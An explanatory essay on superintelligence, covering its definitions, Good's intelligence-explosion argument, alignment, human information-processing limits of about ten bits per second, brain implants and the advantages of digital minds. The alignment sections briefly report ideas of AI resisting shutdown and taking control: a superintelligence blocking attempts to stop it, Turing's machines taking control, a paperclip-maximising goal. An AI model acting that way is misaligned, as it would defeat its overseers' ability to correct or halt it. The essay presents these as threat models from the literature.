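# Superintelligence and the limits of human thought: the case for building it, the danger and the promise

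## What is superintelligence, and how is it tied to the limits of human thought?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether people could build one and what would happen if they did. Much of that argument starts from the limits of the human brain. People think slowly, attend to few things at once and share ideas through speech and writing, so a machine without those limits might solve problems that people cannot. Some writers fear that such a machine would cause human extinction, while others hope that it would end disease and make other dangers easier to handle. Several of the people who most shaped the subject have thought both outcomes possible.

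### The definition

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and exact definition of the idea. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, used the word "ultraintelligent" for a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is demanding because the machine must be far better than the best person at each intellectual activity.

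The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge set a lower threshold. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of entities with greater than human intelligence, but didn't require them to be much more intelligent. They might be machines, but they might also come from computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He called the moment of their arrival "the Singularity" and thought existing models of the future would stop working after it.

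Most writers now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". An earlier version, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), makes the comparison with the best human brains and lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. It doesn't specify what a superintelligence must be made of, so either a digital computer or cultured brain tissue could qualify. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might "possibly" do better research than all of humanity combined, but his definition doesn't require this.

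The demand for breadth is there to exclude machines that already beat people at one thing. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, pointed out that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. Bostrom's own example in 2003 was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, which he ruled out because it could only play chess and wasn't vastly better than the best humans even at that. Later chess programs are far stronger than any person, which removes his second reason and leaves the first standing. A scale from Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, makes the point easier to see, because it grades a machine separately in each domain: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. A modern chess program is strongly superhuman in one domain and useless in nearly all the others. A superintelligence has to reach one of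 the top two grades everywhere. (The "optimal" grade covers tasks with a ceiling, such as tic-tac-toe, where nobody can improve on perfect play.)

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do, at about their level. Müller and Bostrom asked about AGI and superintelligence separately when they surveyed AI researchers and philosophers in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the term AGI, which they thought might put some respondents off, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Another question asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Real systems probably won't match either definition exactly, because any machine that equaled people at everything else would already be far better than them at arithmetic.

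### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could be "super".

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to think as it does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation that runs ten thousand times faster than the original brain and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a four-hour afternoon would give the emulation 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without sleep. At a million times human speed, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

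A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. An example would be a scientific community with far more members and much better organisation than today's. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's 2003 paper, in which he denied that corporations or the scientific community were superintelligences, partly because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. By 2014 he accepted that a collective could qualify, but existing ones still fell short because the whole system had to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system", in the wording given on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement. Collectives do best on work that splits into parts. Looking up a fact on the internet is used as an example in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading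 group on his 2014 book. One person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

Quality superintelligence is harder to define. Pablo and Leo's wiki entry on the same forum, *Quality superintelligence*, gives Bostrom's definition as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual illustration is the gap between people and other animals. Vinge used it in 1993, when he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. He called a merely fast mind "weak superhumanity" and complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only that kind.

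Bostrom held that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, since a fast mind could spend its extra centuries designing a better one. Vinge's example of the dog suggests that this would work only if the fast mind were capable of such research from the start, however much time it had.

### What "cognitive bandwidth" can mean

The word "bandwidth" comes from communications engineering, and people who apply it to minds use it for at least three different things.

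"Bandwidth" sometimes means information throughput, the rate in bits per second at which a person's choices determine the outcome of a task. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among eight such options carries three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Someone who picks the right one of eight buttons twice a second therefore has a throughput of six bits per second. Measured human rates are very low by computer standards. Vinge used "bandwidth" in a related sense, for the links between minds, and expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate much faster than speech or written messages allow.

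Another limit is working memory, the number of items a person can hold in mind at once. When most people try to multiply 347 by 286 without paper, each step is easy, but they forget the partial results before they can add them up.

Another factor is speed of thought, or how quickly one mental step follows another. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates the book of that name, put the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one. Good guessed at a similar ratio for computers in the 1960s, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. But he thought that even at that speed, an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of operations under way at the same time.

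Some of these limits can be eased without easing the others. A pencil extends working memory but does not speed up thought. A faithful brain emulation running at ten thousand times normal speed would think faster and, if its surroundings could keep up, output more bits per second, but it would hold no more items in mind at once than the original person.

The standard definition of superintelligence concerns performance, meaning what a system can get done. Popular accounts sometimes describe it as the point where machines exceed biological bandwidth, but that doesn't work as a definition. An ordinary laptop already moves more bits per second than a person's choices do, stores more items and runs through its steps faster, and nobody thinks it superintelligent. A quality superintelligence also need not be faster than a typical human mind.

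Human limits may explain why a superintelligence would matter so much. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom observed that every invention and every theory has had to pass through a human intellect, and he suggested that human brain power is "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilization develops. By intelligence he meant creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning, so his claim is much broader than anything that could be stated in bits per second.

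### Good's intelligence explosion

If human brain power limits progress in general, it also limits progress in building machines. Good's best-known argument starts from this point and has four steps.

1. Suppose that people build one ultraintelligent machine. By definition it far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
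4. Each of those is a better designer in turn, and the process repeats.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

The first two steps are fairly safe, since one is a supposition and the other is hard to deny. The second half of the third step is doubtful. A machine could be a better designer than every living engineer and still be unable to improve on its own design, because that is a different task from outperforming people. The fourth step also requires the improvements to continue.

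In his 2009 version of the argument, Bostrom starts from a "seed AI", a machine intelligence that can easily modify itself, and adds that each cycle of improvement is faster than the one before. The explosion depends on that acceleration. If the first redesign takes a time T and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time before it, then all the redesigns together take T/(1 − r). With a first cycle of one year and r at one half, an unlimited series of improvements fits inside two years. If every cycle takes a year, there is no explosion in time. If the easy improvements go first, so that each cycle takes longer than the last, progress slows down. We can't tell from Good's argument which of these cases is the real one.

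Bostrom thought the last step to superintelligence might take weeks or even hours. Most people he and Müller surveyed expected it to take much longer. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty. Among the 29 highly cited AI authors who replied, the medians were 5% and 50%. The survey is over a decade old and only 31% of those invited answered, so it mainly shows that a minority of respondents expected an abrupt explosion, even though the group included many enthusiasts for general AI.

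Good had been working towards the argument for some years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, traces it to a 1959 piece. Another early version (Good, 1962) started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought that spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and that spending a small percentage more would produce one with that of a baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

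Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge was more careful, saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's missed date is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't affect his argument, which only concerns what would happen after the first such machine exists.

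### Alignment and existential catastrophe

Good made his remark about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote him without this condition, as the collection on organism.earth does.

Alignment is the modern term for the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value. Bostrom's 2003 paper used "friendliness" for much the same thing. The definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee this match, because it covers ability but not goals. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have no aim except to make as many paperclips as it could.

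What a machine's makers "intend" can also differ from what other people "value." Bostrom described a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, so it pursues something they never intended. He also described creators who deliberately build a machine to serve only themselves. That machine does exactly what its makers intend, but it is badly misaligned from everyone else's point of view.

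An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilization recovered. Everyone could also survive an existential catastrophe, as in Bostrom's example of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable in advance but turns out to have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

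### How danger and promise came to stand together

In a 1951 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. Good put the promise first, opening his 1960s paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He mentioned the danger only in the half-sentence about docility. Vinge thought Good said far too little about it, and objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. In his own essay, Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results and immortality among the best ones.

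Bostrom's 2003 paper gives comparable weight to the promise and the danger of superintelligence, both of which come from its great capability. A superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty and extend life indefinitely, but it might also be able to block any attempt to stop it, so a mistake in its goals could be fatal.

The pairing of danger and promise reached a wide public in 2014, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom worked, highlighted another line from the article, about "potentially the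 best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity".

Müller and Bostrom's survey asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they put 24% on the best outcome, 18% on the worst, and 58% on the three in between. The highly cited AI authors among them put 72% on those three.

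## How much information can a human mind handle?

People can make choices at about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister (2024) reached this figure in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* from measurements, some more than seventy years old, of typing, speech, memory contests, video games and laboratory tasks. By comparison, a typical American home downloads data at about 262 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024).

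### Counting the bits in a behavior

In most real choices the options aren't equally likely, and a predictable choice carries less information than an unpredictable one. The standard measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible action. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

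It's harder to apply this to a person, because the number of possible actions depends on how closely the observer looks. Someone scratching a toe makes far more distinguishable movements in microns than in centimetres. Zheng and Meister get around this by giving the person a task. For a typist, hitting a different key is a different action, while hitting the same key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91 is noise. They then subtract the noise:

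I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions. H(A|C) is the uncertainty about those actions that remains for someone who knows the whole context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. When a typist copies a manuscript without errors, H(A|C) is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke, so the typist's throughput is the entropy of the text typed each second.

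A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar might suggest log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, for each keystroke, which would put the typist at 48 bits per second. But English is so predictable that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put its entropy at only about one bit per character. So the estimate is

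2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the researchers explained this as a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, so they do seem to depend on the predictability of English. That is a good reason to count each keystroke as one bit rather than 4.8.

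Slow fingers are probably not the only reason typing is slow. Speech doesn't use the fingers, yet a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation is about 160 words a minute, or only 13 bits per second. Blindfolded cube solving separates looking from moving more cleanly, because the competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second. If the hands were the main bottleneck, the inspection should have taken far less time than the turning, which took about 7.3 seconds.

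The cube solver also has to remember the arrangement, so the limit might be on how fast people can store information. Zheng and Meister checked this with contests that require people to remember things for longer. In Speed Cards, a contestant studies a shuffled deck and has to recall its order, starting five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52!, or about 2²²⁶, possible orders. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. The longer wait evidently didn't require slower study.

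All of these results come from experts, and several are world records. Ten bits per second is therefore closer to what people can do at their best than to what they ordinarily do, which for most people is far below any limit.

### How far the estimates spread

Zheng and Meister list twelve activities, with rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
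|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits studied in five minutes |
| Choice-reaction tests | about 5 | Pressing the key that matches a lamp |
| Tetris | about 7 | Placements by top players |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| StarCraft | 10 | Actions by professional players |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 | Fast arm movements between targets |
| Blindfolded cube solving | 11.8 | 65 bits inspected in 5.5 seconds |
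| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Speed Cards | 17.7 | 226 bits studied in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters covered by each eye fixation |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 | Drawings named after half a second |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Speech rate times information density |

The figures at the top of the table are less certain than those in the middle. The reading figure assumes that the eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters each time, at one bit a letter. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. By the rule used for typing, that would be only about 20 bits per second. People can skim at up to 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

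The speech figure still includes much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, found a much lower rate when they took more of the context into account. They used a language model to estimate the probability of each word in a large collection of recorded English conversations from the 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it. A word with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of one in sixteen carries four. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is much more predictable, and so carries fewer bits, after a remark about eating more fish. The average across almost 55,000 twelve-word stretches was about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second.

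That is a third of the figure in the table, and it agrees with Zheng and Meister's estimate for listening, which they reached by a different method. People may predict each other's words better than the model does, because they can also see gestures and have information the model lacks. In that case, the figure should be an upper bound. If the model predicts better, the true rate for a human listener could be higher. Bergey and DeDeo also stress that they measured an average for unstructured conversation and that some seconds of speech carry far more information.

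The Tetris entry looks too low. A T-shaped piece can go in about 36 places, so each placement carries up to 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces a second, which gives an upper bound of around 18 bits per second. The published figure of 7 seems to come from multiplying the 36 placements by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm. The StarCraft figures also differ, with 10 in the table and up to 16.7 in the paper's appendix for the most intense moments of battle.

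Other measurements are lower. In choice-reaction tests, which the psychologist W. E. Hick began in 1952, people responded to one lamp from a set of two to ten, and their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes that this implies a constant rate of information gain, however hard the choice. Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied both the uncertainty of what people saw and the time they had to see it. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), they estimated that cognitive control, which selects what reaches conscious thought, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second.

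"Ten bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a fixed constant, and a range of about 3 to 50 fits the evidence better. This imprecision makes little difference to most arguments about human limits, because they usually compare the human rate with a figure in the millions.

### The contrast with the senses

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, nearly all of it through the eyes. A cone, the light-sensitive cell used for daylight vision, can produce about 100 distinguishable voltages and change its output about 20 times a second. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, that is about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this down to a billion, divide by ten, and call the result, 100 million, the "sifting number".

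I think this ratio is too high, for two reasons. First, the 1.6 billion figure includes redundant information, while the typing estimate already excludes the predictable part of English. The figure is the most that the cones could transmit if each received its own rapidly changing light, but in a real scene neighboring cones mostly receive nearly the same light. Second, the total falls quickly on the way to the brain. Zheng and Meister put the ceiling for the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig eyes. If the count starts at the optic nerve, the brain reduces the information by a factor of between 1 million and 10 million.

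That is still an enormous reduction. Zheng and Meister note that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, can transmit about as many bits per second as all of a person's behavior.

Zheng and Meister think the common impression of seeing far more than ten bits' worth of detail at a glance is an illusion. The whole scene seems sharp because any part of it is sharp when we look at it, but anyone who stares at one letter on a page can read only a few letters on either side. Zheng and Meister also doubt that photographic memory is an exception. The artist Stephen Wiltshire draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in 10,000 bits, at about 4 bits per second.

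### One thought at a time

Zheng and Meister attribute much of this reduction to the brain's switch from parallel to serial work. The part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes has about 10,000 modules, which simultaneously analyze different small patches of the image. Deliberate thought seems to handle one task at a time. When two tasks compete, people delay the second until they have dealt with the first, an effect psychologists call the psychological refractory period. At a party, a guest can pick one conversation out of the noise but can't follow all of them. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would be a huge advantage.

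Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit goes back to the first animals with nervous systems, which used them to steer towards food and away from predators. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it has no use for several courses at once. Human thought may reuse this machinery to "navigate" among ideas. This would fit with how memory champions often store a list, by imagining a walk through a familiar neighborhood and placing the items along the route. But the explanation is speculative and would be hard to test, and it doesn't show how the brain enforces the limit.

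A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain the limit. One realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimeter of cortex. A fruit fly manages flight, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which handles goals and plans, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister speculate that many of these neurons direct the rapid switching between small jobs that everyday life demands, such as the 45 involved in making tea.

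Serial thought doesn't explain the whole gap either. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at ten bits per second each. That would be 10,000 bits per second, still 100,000 times less than a billion. And a mind that does one thing at a time could in principle do each thing quickly. Nobody has found the part of the brain that creates the bottleneck, so we can't yet tell whether every thinking system would need one or it is an accident of how brains evolved.

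### Working memory

The psychologist George Miller's classic estimate is that working memory holds seven items, plus or minus two, and *Artificial Stupidity* cites this figure as a basic limit on human information processing. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true capacity is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. The two figures don't really conflict, because people given a list of digits usually rehearse and group them.

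Grouping matters because the limit applies to "chunks", and a chunk can be almost anything a person already knows as a unit. Someone who knows binary can read the nine digits 101100111 in threes as 5, 4 and 7, and then has only three things to remember. Xie and Alanwar mention the best-known case, chess masters, who recall a position by familiar groups of pieces that a novice sees as unrelated.

Stating the size of working memory in bits is misleading, because a person who can hold seven chunks can hold very different amounts of information, depending on what they have learned. Seven binary digits carry 7 bits, seven decimal digits about 23, and seven words from a list of 1,000 about 70.

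Chunking can greatly extend what a person is able to reason about. Xie and Alanwar describe an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. When the analysts wrote a definition out in full, replacing each named concept with its own definition and so on down, its length grew exponentially with the depth of nesting. With the names left in, the length stayed roughly constant. So a mathematician can reason about objects that nobody could hold in mind in expanded form, but only after years of study to learn the right chunks.

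Chunking increases how much people can remember far more than how fast they can take it in. The record holder for memorizing binary digits recalled 1,467, about 200 times Miller's seven, but still took them in at about five bits per second. Listeners forget the exact sounds of speech almost at once, so they must chunk them into words and phrases as they arrive.

### Is ten bits per second the right number?

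Zheng and Meister's method works only for tasks with a correct result. They leave out dancing and dreaming, for example, because nobody knows how to define a throughput for either. The main published objection is that they also leave out the unconscious control of movement.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepts the finding for conscious tasks and has called it "airtight". But he thinks the rate could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were included, according to *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025). He and J. Andrew Pruszynski developed this objection in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. Xie and Alanwar summarize the comment as arguing that unconscious motor control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information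 throughput.

I think the task determines whether the small adjustments of walking are noise, like the exact duration of a keystroke. If the task is to cross a stream on wet stones, whether the person falls in depends on corrections at the ankles and hips, so Zheng and Meister's definition ought to count them. They are noise for a task such as choosing which way to go.

How much they would add is unclear. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, gives a figure of 465 bits per second. It takes 14 major joint groups, allows each of them ten positions and samples them ten times a second:

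14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This calculation assumes that each joint can take any position, regardless of what the other joints are doing or where it was a tenth of a second earlier. Real joints move together and can't jump between positions. This is the same mistake as counting 4.8 bits for each of a typist's keystrokes, and probably a worse one, so 465 is better treated as a loose upper limit for this crude model of the body than as a measurement.

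Zheng and Meister analyze only one example of automatic steering, and it suggests the opposite. They calculated a throughput of only 0.62 bits per second from published recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn as the scene rotated around it. But the experiment covered only one dimension of flight control, and they admit that a freely flying insect may do better.

Unconscious learning raises a similar problem. At ten bits per second, a person who studied without sleep for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 250,000 times as much. The two figures are compatible if the brain keeps almost none of what it sees. Zheng and Meister argue that it may need to keep very little. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual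 systems adapted to a range of orientations of about 40 degrees instead of the normal 180. Learning that fact takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The argument works well for simple statistics of images, but it explains little about how a child learns to walk or to recognize faces.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. A skilled cube solver makes only a few high-level decisions each second, such as which face to turn next. The spinal cord, trained habits, the sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism then handle the details. On this view, the ten bits measure how often a person updates the goal, and most of the complexity lies in carrying it out. That seems right to me, and it means the figure holds for deliberate thought but doesn't describe everything the brain does.

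The argument about superintelligence depends mostly on deliberate thought, so Sauerbrei's objection weakens it only a little. A more serious problem is that throughput doesn't measure how difficult or how good the thinking is. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces just under five bits of information. If the choice takes five minutes, the throughput is less than 0.02 bits per second, far below that of someone copying a shopping list. Bergey and DeDeo make a related point about speech. When a teacher has to tell a student that they failed, the context makes "F" almost certain, so the word carries very little information. The teacher may still pause before saying it to check that the grade is correct.

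### Would a brain implant help?

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people need a faster connection to computers. "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow," he said in a 2018 interview with Joe Rogan. He said the company's long-term purpose was to build a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. His argument depends on people thinking much faster than they can type or speak.

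Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They suggest that a person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second and mistakes this for having them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, however many electrodes it had, so he could just use a telephone. Their best evidence is that people take in information at about the same rate when they study cubes and cards, which requires little movement, as when they type. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

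Zador's "may" is appropriate. As Jiang points out, all the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head, but no one who believes in such a stream has measured it yet.

Jiang's main contribution is to separate three things that "bandwidth" can mean for an implant:

- **interface capacity**, or how many neural signals the electrodes can record or stimulate;
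- **decodable information**, or how many distinct brain states a computer can tell apart in those signals;
- **confirmed expression**, or how much of this the person can recognize and approve as what they meant.

More electrodes directly raise the interface's capacity and often improve decoding, but they help much less with confirmation. A speech implant might pick up a word that the user is about to say, is reading silently, or has decided not to say. The better it gets at reading these words, the more the user has to sort out. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first and strongly diminishing ones later. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it explains why a hundredfold increase in electrodes may increase communication by far less than a hundredfold.

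Measured rates for brain implants are still below those of ordinary speech. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. The fastest implant they cite, from 2023, decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. That is about 5 bits per second by the rule they use for typing, before allowing for errors. This is a very large gain for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but a healthy person can already dictate more than twice as fast.

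Devices that don't require surgery can be much slower. A 2026 test of pointing and clicking, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, a brain-computer interface worn on the head. This result is a poor guide to what implants could do, but it shows that a direct link to the brain isn't automatically faster than a hand.

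Musk has a point about slow typists. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces only about 3.3 bits per second, so a perfect implant might triple their output before it reached ten bits per second. Dictation already offers most of that improvement.

An implant that sends information into the brain faces a similar difficulty, because the eyes already deliver far more than people can use. Zheng and Meister note that blind patients whose implants send raw camera images into their eyes have all remained legally blind. They recommend a device that describes the scene in words instead. Jiang also doubts that physical skills can be uploaded. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of their own hands and on years of correcting errors, so copying a pianist's brain activity into another person wouldn't be enough.

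A computer can get more done with the same few bits from its user by guessing what the user wants and asking for approval. Jiang expects this to raise the effective rate of communication. But a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whether the user is approving a word or a hundred-page plan, so as the computer's guesses get longer, the user decides a smaller share of their content.

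## Which human limits would machines escape, and is that enough for superintelligence?

A mind running on a computer would escape most of the limits that biology places on human thought. It could think faster, keep more in mind at once, copy itself and pass on what it had learned as a file. These advantages would make it a superintelligence only if it also reasoned well, which speed and memory don't guarantee. The AI systems of late 2026, for example, do very well on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, but much worse when they have to judge what is worth doing.

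### The advantages of a digital mind

Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Half of them concern hardware, starting with speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. In half a second, a brain can complete only about a hundred steps in sequence, so it relies on billions of neurons working at the same time. This works well for recognizing a face but not for long division, where each step needs the result of the last one. Many important algorithms also require long sequences of dependent steps.

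Signals also travel much faster inside a computer. Nerve fibers carry them at 120 meters a second or less, while light travels 300 million meters a second. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts of a system had to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain would have to fit in about 0.11 cubic meters, a ball some 60 centimeters across, while an electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters, about the size of a dwarf planet. Human brains are much smaller than 60 centimeters across, so the skull and the food supply evidently limit their size before signal speed does. Computers have neither limit and can fill a warehouse.

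A machine could also have a larger memory. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, but thinks a mind that could hold many more items at once might intuitively grasp relationships that people have to work out laboriously. Hardware also doesn't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades, as brains do.

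The software advantages could matter as much as speed. People take two or three decades to become productive, and *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18. Another copy of a trained program costs only the hardware it runs on. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that periodically pool their databases, so that each one knows whatever any of them learned in the last hour. If they all had the same goal, they would also avoid the disagreements that slow down human organizations. But copies also share weaknesses, so when one misreads a problem, the others will tend to misread it in the same way.

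A digital mind would also be easier to change. Sotala describes one that makes thousands of altered copies of itself, tests each at length and keeps the best. Changes to software can produce large gains. On one production-planning benchmark, better algorithms improved performance by a factor of about 43,000 between 1988 and 2003, while faster hardware improved it by a factor of about 1,000. Bostrom adds that people see effortlessly because a large part of the brain specializes in vision, but they must use general-purpose thought for engineering and programming. A machine could have specialized circuits for those tasks too.

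Whether a mind can be edited or its contents shared depends on its internal structure. Sotala points out that a mind has to understand its own architecture to know which changes make sense. Bostrom expects memory swapping to work only between minds that store their knowledge in a common format, which the first brain emulations wouldn't have. A company can already copy a large language model exactly and run thousands of copies at once, but nobody can reliably change a single skill in one by hand.

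### What holds the brain back, and what it does cheaply

Evolution can't easily produce a brain with the same advantages. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains why each obvious improvement has a drawback. A larger brain needs longer nerve fibers, so signals take longer to cross it. Thicker fibers carry signals faster, but doubling a fiber's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%. As brains grow, wiring also takes up a larger share of their volume, leaving less for the cells that do the computing.

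Smaller parts would shorten the distances, but they are less reliable. Neurons fire by opening protein gates called ion channels, and heat alone can open one. A thick fiber has so many channels that one accidental opening has little effect, but in a thin fiber it can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that fibers become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometers. The thinnest fibers in the brain probably already produce about six accidental signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

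Humans have done well within these limits. Their neurons stay small as the brain gets larger, so 86 billion of them fit into 1.4 kilograms. A rodent with that many neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain. Transistors, like neurons, become unreliable as they shrink, but engineers can switch to a new material or start again with a new design, while evolution can only modify what already exists.

The brain's great advantage is its low energy use. It uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, or roughly 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, can draw 700 watts, and a large model needs several. This difference matters most when a company copies a model, because it can duplicate the files for almost nothing but has to supply power to every copy it runs.

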